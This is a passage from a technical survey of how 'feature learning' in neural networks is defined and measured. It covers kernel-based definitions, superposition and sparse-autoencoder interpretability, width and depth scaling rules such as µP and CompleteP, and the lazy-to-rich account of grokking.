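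The identity is more reliable than the ansatz but less informative about the task. It would hold even for a network that had memorized random labels, if training had converged. A match between the network's AGOP and the target's also doesn't guarantee a good fit. Adding a constant of 1,000 to a perfect predictor ruins the fit but leaves the AGOP unchanged. A good fit doesn't guarantee matching AGOPs either. Tansley and colleagues take the target cos(n²x₁)/n + x₂ and the predictor x₂. For n = 100, the error is never more than 0.01, but the target's slope in x₁ is so steep that the two AGOPs are almost entirely different.

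The AGOP is more useful as evidence about a particular network than as a definition. Tansley and colleagues trained ReLU networks with two to five layers on targets that depended on 5 directions out of 20, and found that the first-layer weights took on the same low-dimensional structure. The match improved when they increased the number of examples from 2,048 to 8,192.

### A definition in five parts

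In *The Geometry of Statistical Feature Learning in Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics*, Shang, Wakayama and colleagues (2026) try to turn the requirement that features capture the structure of the task into a formal definition. They criticize existing work for mostly examining whether hidden layers change, and for leaving open which features a network learns and why those features improve its predictions.

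Suppose the labels are f*(x) plus noise, and an algorithm turns P examples into a predictor f̂. The algorithm starts with a kernel K₀ and ends with a kernel K that depends on the data. For a two-layer network, K is the feature kernel after training. Order the eigenfunctions of K by eigenvalue, and call the first k of them the *learned features*. The algorithm has the feature-learning property for this problem if five conditions hold as P goes to infinity, with k growing more slowly than P:

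1. The difference between K and K₀, averaged over pairs of inputs, does not go to zero.
2. The predictor f̂ is exactly a linear function ĝ of the feature map that belongs to K.
3. Some linear function g of the same feature map approximates f*, with an error that goes to zero.
4. Almost all of g lies on the first k eigenfunctions. In symbols, T = Σ_(j>k) γⱼgⱼ² goes to zero, where gⱼ is the coefficient of g on eigenfunction j and the weights γⱼ ≥ 0 are fixed in advance.
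5. The algorithm benefits from this. With probability approaching 1, the squared distance between the predictions of ĝ and g is at most ε + ω(T), where ε goes to zero and ω is an increasing function with ω(0) = 0.

The first condition is close to Yang and Hu's criterion, except that the number of examples goes to infinity instead of the width. The third and fourth are new. Training must have moved the target onto a few leading eigenfunctions. It isn't enough for the features to be able to express the target, because a fixed kernel may also do that with the target spread over thousands of eigenfunctions. When training has concentrated the target in this way, Shang and colleagues expect an error of order k/P. With k = 51 learned features and P = 10,000 examples, that is about 0.005, up to a constant.

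They describe this as a "base–fiber" structure, a term from geometry. In a two-layer network, the base is the set of possible distributions of the hidden weights. Each distribution determines a set of features, and the fiber above it contains every way to combine those features into an output. Training picks a point in the base, and fitting the last layer happens within the fiber above that point.

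Shang and colleagues exclude spectral methods, such as ridge regression with a fixed kernel. These methods can meet the last four conditions if someone has chosen a kernel that suits the target, but they fail the first because, in the paper's words, "no features are learned, they are only used". The exclusion agrees with the older contrast between learned and hand-designed features, and it shows that the definition requires more than good prediction.

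The LASSO can qualify as feature learning, although it is a linear method from classical statistics. It fits a weighted sum of the inputs with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights, which sets many of them to exactly zero. Shang and colleagues treat the inputs with nonzero weights as the learned features, so K(x, x′) is the inner product of x and x′ over those inputs. Standard LASSO algorithms start with all weights at zero, which makes K₀ zero. If the target depends on 3 of 1,000 uncorrelated inputs of variance 1 and the LASSO selects exactly those 3, the average squared difference between K and K₀ is 3, and the first condition holds. The other conditions hold if the LASSO recovers the right inputs and its error goes to zero with more data. The target must also depend on at least one input, because otherwise there is nothing to select. Shang and colleagues acknowledge that the LASSO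 selects its features from an existing list and doesn't construct any.

This example exposes a weakness in the definition. Whether an algorithm counts as learning features depends on how one assigns it a kernel. Ridge regression can also start with all weights at zero. If its kernel covers only the inputs with nonzero weights, as the LASSO's does, that kernel also starts at zero and becomes nonzero, and with a fixed number of inputs ridge regression appears to meet all five conditions. Shang and colleagues would presumably reply that ridge regression has its full kernel from the start. That is reasonable, but the five conditions don't require it.

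### What the definition establishes for a network

The main example in Shang and colleagues' paper is a very wide two-layer network trained by gradient descent with added noise. The amount of noise is called the temperature. They fix the output weights, keep the hidden weight vectors at length one, and assume Gaussian inputs. The target has the form Σⱼ aⱼσ(wⱼ*·x), where σ is the network's own nonlinearity and the M directions wⱼ* are well separated.

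They prove that if the temperature goes to zero as the data grow, the trained hidden weights gather around the true directions, and the share of units near wⱼ* approaches aⱼ. The noise pushes the weights apart, so this clustering comes from the data and not from a built-in preference for it. The number of learned features is k = M(d + 1), because each of the M directions contributes the function σ(wⱼ*·x) and d functions that correct for small errors in the direction. At a suitably low temperature, the prediction error is of order Md/P, up to logarithmic factors.

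For a single direction, Shang and colleagues cite a lower bound on the error of order d^p/P for common kernel methods that use the random initial features. Here p is the *information exponent*, the degree of the first term in σ that carries information about the direction. With 50 inputs and p = 3, the bound is proportional to 125,000/P, while the trained network's error is proportional to 50/P.

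The result covers a narrow case, however. The bound on training time grows exponentially with the number of examples. Shang and colleagues give an example in which the target uses a different nonlinearity from the network and the method fails even with unlimited data. The output weights are also fixed, so the last layer isn't trained. In their proof ĝ and g are the same function, so the fifth condition holds automatically. The theorem is strong evidence that training can find hidden directions, but it hardly tests the part of the definition about how the last layer uses them.

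### The unknown target

This definition seems of little use for settling whether a real network has learned features, because it can't be checked on photographs or text. The third, fourth and fifth conditions all refer to f*, directly or through g, and f* is known only in theory. Every condition also describes a limit that no single trained network reaches. Someone with an image classifier can measure how far its kernel has moved, but that is the one part of the definition that the other views already include.

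Shang and colleagues defend the definition with a different purpose in mind, which is to find out what kinds of structure a given architecture and training method can discover without having them specified in advance. They call the property "problem-specific adaptivity", meaning that it belongs to an algorithm together with a particular problem. A known target helps because researchers can check whether the algorithm found the right structure. Shang and colleagues argue that practical problems are not arbitrary and usually contain structure of this sort. No method can learn every problem well, but one that finds such structure from data gets what they call an "inexpensive lunch" rather than a free one.

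This is a good defence of the definition as a tool for theory. It leaves open whether photographs and text resemble multi-index functions closely enough for the theorems to matter.

The objection is also a little too strong. Even if f* is unknown, the average product of the labels and an eigenfunction estimates the coefficient of f* on that eigenfunction, because the noise in the labels averages out. A researcher could use held-out examples to estimate how much of the target the first 50 eigenfunctions capture before and after training. Measures such as manifold capacity, which describes how easily a linear readout can separate classes, also need only labels. But such checks can't distinguish a shortcut, such as the ten label-encoding pixels in Nam and colleagues' images, from the intended pattern.

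Dandi and colleagues take another approach that starts from data. In their theory, a feature becomes learnable once its correlation with the label rises above the noise expected from a finite sample, and the noise level depends on the current kernel. They used this theory to design an algorithm that builds each layer from the eigenvectors of the matrix C, without backpropagation. They tested it on separating animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10. With few examples and short training, it had a lower test error than networks trained layer by layer with gradient descent. This suggests that simple correlations with the label can reveal structure in ordinary images, at least the part that networks learn early.

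## The view that features are directions with a meaning

In the views described so far, "features" has meant a whole feature map, a kernel or a subspace. Interpretability researchers, who try to work out how trained networks arrive at their outputs, use the word for individual properties of the input that a network represents, such as a dog's snout in a photograph or the past tense in a sentence. One can count these features and sometimes name them. In this sense, feature learning is the appearance of such features during training.

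### One property, one direction

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, consider three working definitions of a feature. Under the first, any function of the input is a feature, but then the mixture "cat plus car" would be as much a feature as "cat". The second includes only properties that people understand, which would leave out, for example, a chemical structure that a protein-folding network has learned but chemists haven't discovered. Under the third, which they tentatively prefer, a feature is a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron (a single hidden unit). They admit that this definition is slightly circular.

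They also suppose that networks usually represent features linearly. Each feature i has a direction Wᵢ in the space of activations, and the activation vector is

h = x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …,

where xᵢ is the strength of feature i in the current input. The strength xᵢ can be a complicated function of the input, and only the step from features to activations is linear. The classic evidence is that word vectors can solve analogies, which suggests a direction for gender. Linear representation is also convenient for the network, because a unit in the next layer computes a weighted sum and can pick out a feature with its own direction in one step.

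The entries of h, which counted as features earlier, need not be features here. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated properties.

### How features can outnumber neurons

A layer with n neurons can have only n perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones can grow exponentially with n. Elhage and colleagues use the term *superposition* for a layer representing more features than it has dimensions. Features in superposition interfere with each other, since one active feature makes others look slightly active. This interference does little harm if features are sparse, meaning that few are active at once.

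Their toy network compresses a list of features x into h = Wx and approximates x as ReLU(Wᵀh + b). For example, with two features and one neuron, setting W = (1, −1) and b = 0 gives h = x₁ − x₂. The input (0.8, 0) gives h = 0.8 and the correct output (0.8, 0), because the ReLU changes the second value from −0.8 to 0. The input (0.8, 0.5) gives h = 0.3 and the output (0.3, 0), which is wrong for both features. If each feature is independently active 5% of the time, both are active in only about one in 40 of the inputs that have any active feature. A network that reserved the neuron for x₁ would lose x₂ in about half of those inputs.

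Elhage and colleagues also trained networks to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were active all the time, the two most important ones got perpendicular directions and the network dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, all five directions formed a regular pentagon. The *feature dimensionality* expresses how much of a dimension each feature gets:

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ·Wⱼ)²,

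where Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ scaled to length one and the sum includes feature i itself. In a pentagon of unit vectors, a feature overlaps with itself by 1, with its two neighbours by cos 72° = 0.31 and with the other two by cos 144° = −0.81. The squares add up to 1 + 0.19 + 1.31 = 2.5, so D = 1/2.5 = 0.4. The five dimensionalities add up to 2, the number of dimensions available.

| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | Sum of squared overlaps | D |
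|---|---|---|---|---|
| A dimension of its own | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1/2 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 1.5 | 2/3 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2.5 | 2/5 |

In toy networks with hundreds of features, the dimensionalities cluster at fractions like these. During training, Elhage and colleagues saw the dimensionalities of individual features jump from one value to another as the loss suddenly dropped. Feature learning in these networks therefore consists of separate events, each at an identifiable point in training. But they had put the features into the data themselves, and they think it is very unclear how much carries over to real networks.

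### Following features through training

In a real network nobody knows the directions Wᵢ in advance. The usual tool for finding them is a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a second network trained on the activations of the first. It computes

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc) and ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec,

where σ is a nonlinearity that leaves most entries of z at zero, and z usually has many more entries than h. Training brings ĥ close to h. Each column of W_dec is then a candidate feature direction, and the matching entry of z shows how active that feature is. The columns together form a *dictionary*.

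Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, trained a small image classifier, ViT-Tiny, for 300 epochs on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. At many checkpoints, they trained an SAE for each of the 12 layers to turn the 192 activations used for classification into 960 candidate features. To look for a feature in another layer or at another epoch, they applied the same SAE to the activations there, and also took the best-matching feature from an SAE trained on those activations. In both cases, they correlated the new ranking of the test images with the original feature's ranking, and they kept the higher correlation.

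Features moved between layers mostly early in training, and mostly towards earlier layers. They shifted by about 2.5 layers on average where movement was strongest, and the share moving deeper never exceeded 4%. Deep layers settled first, but some features from early layers lasted longest. In the sample from epoch 1, 70 of 825 features responded mainly to one class, compared with 461 of 1,406 in the sample from epoch 300.

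The tracking rule is lenient. It counts a feature as present wherever the correlation exceeds half of its best match elsewhere, so a feature whose best match is only 0.2 can "live" and "migrate" on correlations barely above 0.1. For this reason, the broad trends are more believable than the history of any one feature.

Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues trained SAEs at seven checkpoints of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, two small public language models (*Features have life history. And we should care*, 2026). They matched features across checkpoints by firing pattern, meaning how strongly each token (a word or piece of a word) activates them. In the smaller model, 51 features persisted through most of training, and 37 of those were present by step 1,000 of 143,000. By then their firing patterns already resembled the final ones, but their directions were nearly unrelated to the final directions.

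### The lottery in the dictionary

*Feature Lottery* (Yang, 2026; not the Yang behind µP) reports a different kind of result, because it studied the training of the SAE while the model, Pythia-160M, stayed frozen. The SAE had 2,048 dictionary entries and trained for 20,000 steps on activations from layer 6. To measure an entry's purity, Yang took the 100 tokens that activate it most and calculated the share that belong to the most common part of speech among them. Random tokens would score 0.22.

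Entries in the top tenth for purity at step 1,000 ended with an average purity of 0.82, and those in the bottom tenth with 0.47. The rank correlation between early and final purity was 0.41, up from close to zero before step 200. Early purity is a useful but imprecise predictor of final purity, since all active entries averaged 0.58 in the one run for which Yang gives that figure. These results don't show when the language model learned its grammar, because it had finished training before the experiment began.

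Yang's theory does apply to networks that are still learning. It fits a set of Gaussian clusters, all starting from the same centre, to the hidden activations. The clusters can separate once their shared precision β (the inverse of their variance) exceeds

β_c = 1/λ_max,

where λ_max is the largest variance of the activations along any direction. In a small transformer learning to add numbers modulo 97, β passed this threshold at about step 37, but the network got new sums right only after about 8,900 steps. Without weight decay, β crossed just as early and the network had still not generalized after 50,000 steps. Crossing the threshold therefore makes clusters possible without showing that useful features have formed.

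### Reading features off the NTK

In *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK*, Lin (2025) looks for features without a dictionary. The *empirical* NTK is the kernel computed from a network's current parameters instead of its initial ones. Each of its eigenvectors on a dataset assigns a number to every input, so one can compare these numbers with any property of the inputs. Lin applies it to networks outside the lazy regime, where NTK theory doesn't guarantee that the eigenvectors mean anything.

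The first test was a network with 512 hidden units that adds two numbers a and b modulo 29. Earlier work had shown that such a network uses waves, meaning sines and cosines of multiples of 2πa/29, 2πb/29 and 2π(a + b)/29. The leading eigenvectors formed two blocks of 56. The first block captured 27.54 of the 28 dimensions of waves in a, and the second captured 26.53 of the 28 dimensions of waves in a + b. Random vectors captured about 1.8. The second block matched its waves poorly at initialization, and the match improved fastest around the time the network began to generalize.

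Lin then tested a pretrained language model, Gemma-3-270M, on 1,024 short excerpts from simple stories. For 13 of 14 grammatical properties of the predicted next word, the best of 25 eigenvectors per layer did better than the best of 25 principal components of the activations. For nouns, the best eigenvector ranked a random positive example above a random negative one 99.4% of the time, compared with 96.4% for the best principal component. As Lin notes, the evidence is correlational, because no experiment changed a direction to see whether the output changed too.

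### Features that were there before training

The first block in Lin's addition network matched the waves in a and b before any training. The first layer's part of the NTK contains the factor x·x′, which is zero unless two addition problems share a number, and this pattern alone produces the waves. Similarly, Stecher and colleagues found that about a third of their persistent features were weakly active at step 0.

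In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with random weights. In many settings, these scored about as well on interpretability and reconstruction as SAEs from trained models. An interpretable direction in a trained network is therefore not evidence that training put it there. To show that it was learned, we have to compare the network with its own initialization, as the activation and kernel views also require.

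### Does the dictionary find features or make them?

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on the same GPT-2 activations, changing only the random seed. They counted two features as the same if the cosine between their directions was at least 0.7. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs, but many features recurred in nearly all of them and a smaller group in almost none.

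Removing some of the stable features harmed reconstruction and next-token prediction far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Together, the unstable features spanned much the same subspace in every run, so they weren't pure noise. The dictionaries apparently had different axes within that subspace, and nothing in the activations favoured one set over another.

Results also vary with the size of the dictionary, since a broad feature in a small dictionary can split into several narrow features in a larger one. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that a correct dictionary still exists. They assume that every activation vector is an exact combination of at most K features from one fixed list. They prove that, if the inputs are varied enough, no other exact dictionary can represent every input with fewer than K features, and any exact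 dictionary with a shorter list must use at least 2K features for some input.

They tested a consequence of the theory on two models that turn text into vectors. About 70% of the features in dictionaries with roughly 4,000 entries had a match in every one of five larger dictionaries, the largest with 131,072 entries. This is good evidence against the idea that dictionaries are arbitrary. But about 30% of the features lacked a match in at least one of the larger dictionaries, and the theorem assumes that a list of features exists, which is the point in dispute.

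### Rotations, and why directions may still be needed

Suppose that training multiplied every activation vector in a layer by the same rotation matrix O, and that the weights applied to those vectors rotated to match. The output would stay the same, and so would the feature kernel, as explained earlier, but every feature direction would change from Wᵢ to OWᵢ. Someone who compared the directions before and after training would conclude that the network had replaced all its features, even though it had learned nothing.

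A slow rotation could also explain the late-settling directions in Stecher and colleagues' models, since it would produce steady firing patterns and drifting directions. They found that putting the step-1,000 directions back into the finished model damaged it about as much as removing the features. But that would happen after a rotation too, because the later layers would have adjusted to the new directions.

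The objection applies to comparing raw coordinates, but a feature can still be identified by what activates it and what it does. After the rotation, feature i is active on the same inputs as before. A later unit whose weights change from v to Ov also still receives xᵢ(v·Wᵢ) from it, because (Ov)·(OWᵢ) = v·Wᵢ.

Feature directions help explain a network's behaviour, and the kernel doesn't identify them. Elhage and colleagues argue that reasoning about a large network requires breaking it into parts that make sense separately. For example, if h = 2W₁ + W₂, with v·W₁ = 3 and v·W₂ = −1, the output v·h is 5, and without the first feature it would be −1. The kernel shows which other inputs resemble this one, but not which property produced the 5.

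This reply succeeds only to the extent that the directions with a recognizable meaning are also the ones that drive the output. In Pythia-160M, Stecher and colleagues replaced the activations with their SAE reconstructions and then removed all 51 persistent features at once. This raised the prediction loss by 0.90 compared with the full reconstructions, while removing a similar number of narrow features had no measurable effect. They then split the 51 by how confidently a language model could label them. Removing the 32 with clear labels, such as sentence openings and word endings, raised the loss by only 0.001. Removing the other 19, many of which respond to broken characters and fragments of text encoding, raised it by 0.91, although with a wide margin of error (0.06 to 2.55). An explanation that used only the clearly labeled features would have left out most of what these predictions depended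 on.

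## Whether the width criterion describes real networks

Yang and Hu's criterion classifies a scaling rule by whether it produces feature learning in the limit of infinite width. A real network has a single, finite width and often dozens of layers. Engineers usually train it for many steps with Adam, which divides each parameter's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's size.

The same finite network can even belong to two scaling rules, one that meets the width criterion and one that fails it. *The Optimization Landscape of SGD Across the Feature Learning Strength* (Atanasov, Meterez et al., 2024) starts from µP and divides the output by a further constant γ, so a larger γ means a smaller output and richer training. At width n, setting γ to 1/√n gives back the NTK parametrization. A µP network of width 10,000 with γ = 0.01 is therefore the same as an NTK-parametrized one, once the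 learning rates match. If γ stays at 0.01 as the network is widened, the activations still move by the same small amount, and the rule meets the criterion. If γ shrinks as 1/√n instead, the movement vanishes and the rule fails. The result depends on how γ changes with width, which the network of width 10,000 does not determine.

### Output scale and learning rate

For a finite network, then, the useful question is how large γ is. Atanasov and colleagues varied γ from 0.00001 to 100,000, together with the learning rate η, in fully connected, convolutional and residual networks and in vision transformers. They trained on fresh or heavily augmented images at every step so that overfitting to repeated examples would not affect the results.

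A linear network with L layers of one unit each is enough to explain most of these observations. Its weights all start at 1 and stay equal, so a single number w describes them. The network's output, minus its initial value and divided by γ, is (w^L − 1)/γ. If the target is 1, w must end at (1 + γ)^(1/L). The table shows the case L = 3.

| γ | Final weight | Largest stable learning rate |
|---|---|---|
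| 0.001 | 1.0003 | 0.0000002 |
| 1 | 1.26 | 0.09 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 22 |

The first network is lazy, while the last network's weights must grow tenfold. The learning rates in the table come from the curvature of the loss at the solution, which is L²w^(2L−2)/γ² for the squared error. Gradient descent can settle at the solution only if the learning rate η is below 2 divided by this curvature. This limit grows as γ² when γ is small and as γ^(2/L) when γ is large, and the trained networks followed the same scaling.

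The learning rate η also has a lower limit. To make progress in T steps, it has to be at least about γ²/T in the lazy regime and γ/T in the very rich regime. With more than two layers, γ/T grows faster than the upper limit, γ^(2/L), so the two limits eventually meet. Ignoring constant factors, they meet at γ = T^(L/(L−2)), which is about 100,000 for five layers and 1,000 steps. Above that γ, the network is too rich to train in T steps at any learning rate.

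On real images, networks with different but sufficiently small γ had the same loss curves, and even vision transformers reached this lazy limit. With very large γ, the loss stayed on a long plateau before suddenly dropping, though the last layer's feature kernel was already aligning with the labels during the plateau. The early loss curves of these large-γ networks coincided once time was rescaled, and the networks ended with similar functions and representations. A yes-or-no answer to whether a network learns features is therefore a fair summary when γ is very small or very large, but a poor one near γ = 1, the default in µP, where behaviour changes gradually from lazy to feature learning.

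A slightly too large learning rate can also take a network out of the lazy regime. Atanasov and colleagues observed that the loss of a lazy network first shoots up, then falls again as the weights reach a flatter region, which earlier work calls a *catapult*. With squared error, the NTK sets the curvature in the lazy regime, so the NTK must have changed if the weights reach a flatter region. Catapults occur in only a narrow band of learning rates for squared error. For cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, the band runs from about γ² to about γ, or from 0.0001 to 0.01 when γ is 0.01.

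### Standard parametrization in practice

Cross-entropy's tolerance for large learning rates also helps explain why wide networks learn features under the standard parametrization. Most engineers use this parametrization, with one learning rate for all layers that they tune again at each model size. In theory, the learning rate can be no larger than about 1/n for width n, and at that rate training changes the hidden activations by an amount that shrinks to zero as the width grows. But the best learning rates for these networks often fall only as about 1/√n.

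Haas, Bordt and colleagues (2025), in *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling*, first tested two explanations based on finite width. The first was that weight updates lose their alignment with the activations they multiply over a long run, so their effects no longer add up as the theory assumes. They measured this alignment in transformers over about 2,000 batches. It weakened during training, but by nearly the same amount at every width, so it can't explain a gap that grows with width. The second was the catapult. They could work out its effect in a two-layer linear network with squared error, where the largest stable learning rate still fell as 1/n.

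They attribute this to the loss function. Suppose the width is 10,000 and the learning rate is 1/√n = 0.01. As explained earlier, one step then moves the output by about 100. With squared error, the next gradient is proportional to the distance from the target, so it is about a hundred times larger than the first, and training diverges. With cross-entropy, the network turns its outputs into probabilities, and the gradient for each class is the predicted probability minus the label, which is never larger than 1, however large the outputs become.

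Haas and colleagues prove that cross-entropy therefore allows a regime of *controlled divergence*, in which the outputs grow without bound as the network widens but the activations and the loss don't. This regime covers learning rates from just above 1/n up to 1/√n. At width 10,000, the typical sizes at the two ends of this range, ignoring constants, are as follows.

| Learning rate | Change in the outputs | Change in first-layer activations | Change in later hidden activations |
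|---|---|---|---|
| 1/n | 1 | 0.000001 | 0.01 |
| 1/√n | 100 | 0.0001 | 1 |

In networks with several hidden layers trained by stochastic gradient descent, the largest stable learning rate fell with width n, roughly as 1/√n under cross-entropy and as 1/n under squared error. The best learning rate usually scaled the same way. The same held under cross-entropy for language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters.

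Yang and Hu's calculation for the standard parametrization is right, but it describes a learning rate that people who train with cross-entropy don't use. The limit that fits practice is among the rules they discarded as unstable. The width criterion still holds in that limit, since hidden activations change by order 1 in every layer except the first, but the outputs don't stay bounded as Yang and Hu required.

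Adam complicates this because it already corrects the size of the gradients. With Adam, the theory predicts that hidden layers need a learning rate proportional to 1/n, and results for deep fully connected networks roughly matched this. Transformers did better with a scaling of about 1/√n, but their best scaling moved towards 1/n when Haas and colleagues removed the trainable scale factors from the normalization layers. They don't claim to predict the best learning rate in general, and they still recommend µP's separate learning rates for each type of layer, because the standard parametrization leaves the first layer almost untrained at large width.

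### A condition on a single layer

Yang and colleagues restate the criterion in a form that someone can check on one weight matrix. For a layer with n_in inputs and n_out outputs, both the matrix and its update should have a spectral norm of about

√(n_out / n_in).

For a layer with 2,500 inputs and 10,000 outputs, √(outputs/inputs) is 2. An input vector with entries of about 1 has length about √2,500 = 50. A weight matrix that stretches it by 2 gives a vector of length about 100, which is again about 1 per entry across 10,000 outputs. If the weight update also stretches the input vector by 2, each output changes by about 1.

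The individual entries of such an update can still be small, for the reason given earlier. If the update comes from a single example, its entries in this layer are about 3% as large as the initial weights. Yang and colleagues found that as µP networks get wider, the relative change measured from the entries can keep falling even while the relative change in spectral norm stays level.

The argument assumes that updates act mainly along the incoming activations, which is exactly true for a single example but not for a large batch. In networks of width 300, Yang and colleagues computed updates from batches of CIFAR-10 images and measured how many directions each update's strength was spread across. The number stayed below 10 out of a possible 300, even for large batches, which supports using the condition on ordinary networks. However, the condition only describes how sizes should scale, so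 it sets no threshold for a single layer. An update with a spectral norm of 0.2 would satisfy it as well as one with a norm of 2, if the ratio held at every width.

### How far features move as the loss falls

Chizat and Netrapalli (2023), in *The Feature Speed Formula*, give an equation that needs no limit at all. Let f be the activations at some layer, ḟ their speed during a very small gradient step, and b the gradient of the loss with respect to f. The parameters up to that layer lower the loss at the rate

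D = Σ η_ℓ‖∇_ℓ‖²,

where the sum runs over those layers and ∇_ℓ is the gradient for the weights of layer ℓ. These parameters affect the loss only through f, so the same rate also equals −b·ḟ, which is ‖b‖‖ḟ‖cos θ if θ is the angle between ḟ and −b. Setting the two equal gives

‖ḟ‖ = D / (‖b‖ cos θ).

This holds at any width and any moment of training. Chizat and Netrapalli call the root-mean-square speed of the activations divided by D the layer's *sensitivity*, and they identify its inverse with laziness. For a layer of m units, the sensitivity is 1/(m · b_rms · cos θ), where b_rms is the typical size of an entry of b.

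The earlier two-layer network of width 10,000 provides a check. In the NTK parametrization, the entries of b are about 0.01 and the angle is small, so the sensitivity is 1/(10,000 × 0.01) = 0.01. Each activation therefore moves by about 0.01 while the loss falls by 1. In the mean-field parametrization, the entries of b are about 0.0001 and the sensitivity is 1. These values match the one-step calculation, but the sensitivity measures laziness for a single layer of a particular network.

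The formula also depends on depth through cos θ, which falls as one over the square root of the depth in a randomly initialized ReLU network without residual connections. At 100 layers it is about 0.1, so the activations move about ten times as far for the same fall in the loss. With a mean-field output scale and learning rates chosen to keep the activations moving at a fixed speed, a very deep network of this kind would meet the activation criterion while its loss hardly fell. Chizat and Netrapalli fix this by making the initial output weights larger with depth. In residual networks, θ stays away from 90 degrees if each block's contribution is small enough.

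The formula covers only plain gradient descent, not Adam. It also applies only at points that the whole signal passes through, so it doesn't cover the layers inside residual blocks, which hold most of a transformer's parameters.

### Lazy blocks in a deep network

A transformer's layers, or blocks, each add something to a running vector of activations. With L blocks, the rule is

h_(ℓ+1) = h_ℓ + L^(−a) F_ℓ(h_ℓ),

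where F_ℓ is the function that block ℓ computes and the exponent a sets how much deep networks shrink each contribution. Researchers have mainly considered a = 1/2 and a = 1.

Such a network can change as a whole while every block stays close to its linear approximation, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose the network has 100 blocks whose changes add up in the same direction, and training has to change the final vector by about 1. Each block must then contribute a change of about 0.01. With a = 1/2, the network multiplies each F by 0.1, so F has to change by only 0.1. The second-order part is about 0.1² = 0.01, which adds up to 100 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.1 over all blocks. With 10,000 blocks, the total is 0.01. Measuring only the last hidden layer would therefore show feature learning, even though the network is approaching one built from linearized blocks. With a = 1, the multiplier is 0.01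 and each F has to change by about 1, so the second-order part doesn't disappear.

Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't be lazy*, therefore require more than movement in the last layer. The representation in every layer must depend nonlinearly on the parameters of that layer and all earlier ones, at any width and depth. They call this *complete feature learning* and name the parametrization with a = 1 *CompleteP*, because only that exponent achieves it. Consistent with the count above, their learning rate for the hidden weights under AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, falls as 1/√L when a is 1/2 and doesn't depend on depth when a is 1.

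In language models with 2 to 128 layers, the best learning rate for two layers stayed the best at every depth only with CompleteP. A second experiment trained models of up to 1.9 billion parameters on 20 tokens per parameter. At the largest size, CompleteP used 11.8% less computation than µP when each had its best shape, and 34.4% less for models with 179 layers. CompleteP also made deep, narrow models more competitive. A common rule of thumb makes a model about 100 times as wide as it is deep, but with CompleteP a ratio of about 10 was still close to the best.

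These savings are large enough to matter to engineers whatever they think of the definition, but they are weaker evidence that lazy blocks were the problem. µP has no correction for depth, so a deep µP model can also suffer from a badly tuned learning rate or unstable training. The comparison between a = 1/2 and a = 1 tests the explanation more directly, and CompleteP (a = 1) reached a lower loss there too. But Dey and colleagues tuned both on two-layer models and did not retune them for depth, which favours the rule whose settings transfer better to deeper models.

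The parts of a transformer can also learn at different times. Han and Ghoshdastidar (2026), in *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs*, study a one-layer transformer that must detect whether a string contains a particular symbol, without being told in advance which symbol. With infinitely many attention heads frozen at random values, training the output layer is a kernel method, and d suitably chosen frozen heads are enough for an alphabet of d symbols. They prove that a number of frozen heads proportional to √d is too few if the constants are small enough and the output weights are not very large. For an alphabet of 10,000 symbols, that is at most about a hundred heads, and with so few, the attention has to be trained too. When both parts trained together, the output layer picked out the right symbol before the attention did. Early in training, such a network behaves much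 like a lazy one, although it can't solve the task that way.

### Grokking and the lazy regime

Yang and Hu's theorems fix the number of training steps as the width grows, so they don't cover very long runs. The best-known case where this matters is *grokking*, in which a network fits its training examples early but performs badly on new ones for a long time before it starts to get them right. Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, explain the delay as a shift from a lazy regime, in which the network fits the data with its initial features as a kernel method would, to a rich regime, in which it learns better features. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) supports this order with a formal analysis in which training quickly reaches the lazy solution, then drifts slowly towards the rich one.

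In *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias*, Singh, Misra and Orvieto (2026) doubt that the account holds for transformers. They trained one-layer transformers to add numbers modulo 113, with cross-entropy and AdamW. Their main objection concerns the output scale, which Kumar and colleagues used to control laziness. Multiplying the output by α multiplies the gradient of a squared error by about α². Kumar and colleagues therefore divided the learning rate by α², so that a lazier network would still take steps of the same size.

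Adam already removes the size of the gradient, so the correction makes its steps too small, by a factor of a hundred when α = 10. Common software also multiplies the weight decay by the learning rate, so the decay becomes a hundred times weaker too. Singh and colleagues confirmed that a larger output scale delayed grokking when they applied the correction. When they kept the learning rate fixed, networks with a larger output scale generalized sooner. In this setting, the delay that looked like an effect of lazy training came from slower training and weaker regularization.

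Singh and colleagues also tracked the activations just before the output layer, using only training examples. The number of directions these activations effectively occupied kept changing throughout training, including before the network generalized. They conclude that the network was in the rich regime most of the time.

That conclusion follows if lazy training means that activations stay fixed. It is less certain if lazy training means staying close to a linear approximation, because a change in activations doesn't by itself show how well the linearized network would have predicted the early fit. The result on the output scale is the stronger of the two, and it applies to any experiment that uses Adam with a control designed for plain gradient descent. Singh and colleagues limit their claims to modular addition with adaptive optimizers, so the lazy-to-rich account may still be right for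 the networks it was first based on, which were trained by gradient descent.

### The starting point of a fine-tuned network

Every version of the criterion compares a network with an earlier state of itself. For a network trained from random weights, that earlier state is clearly the random weights. But engineers often fine-tune a pretrained model on a second task, and then the "initial" state could be either the random weights or the pretrained ones.

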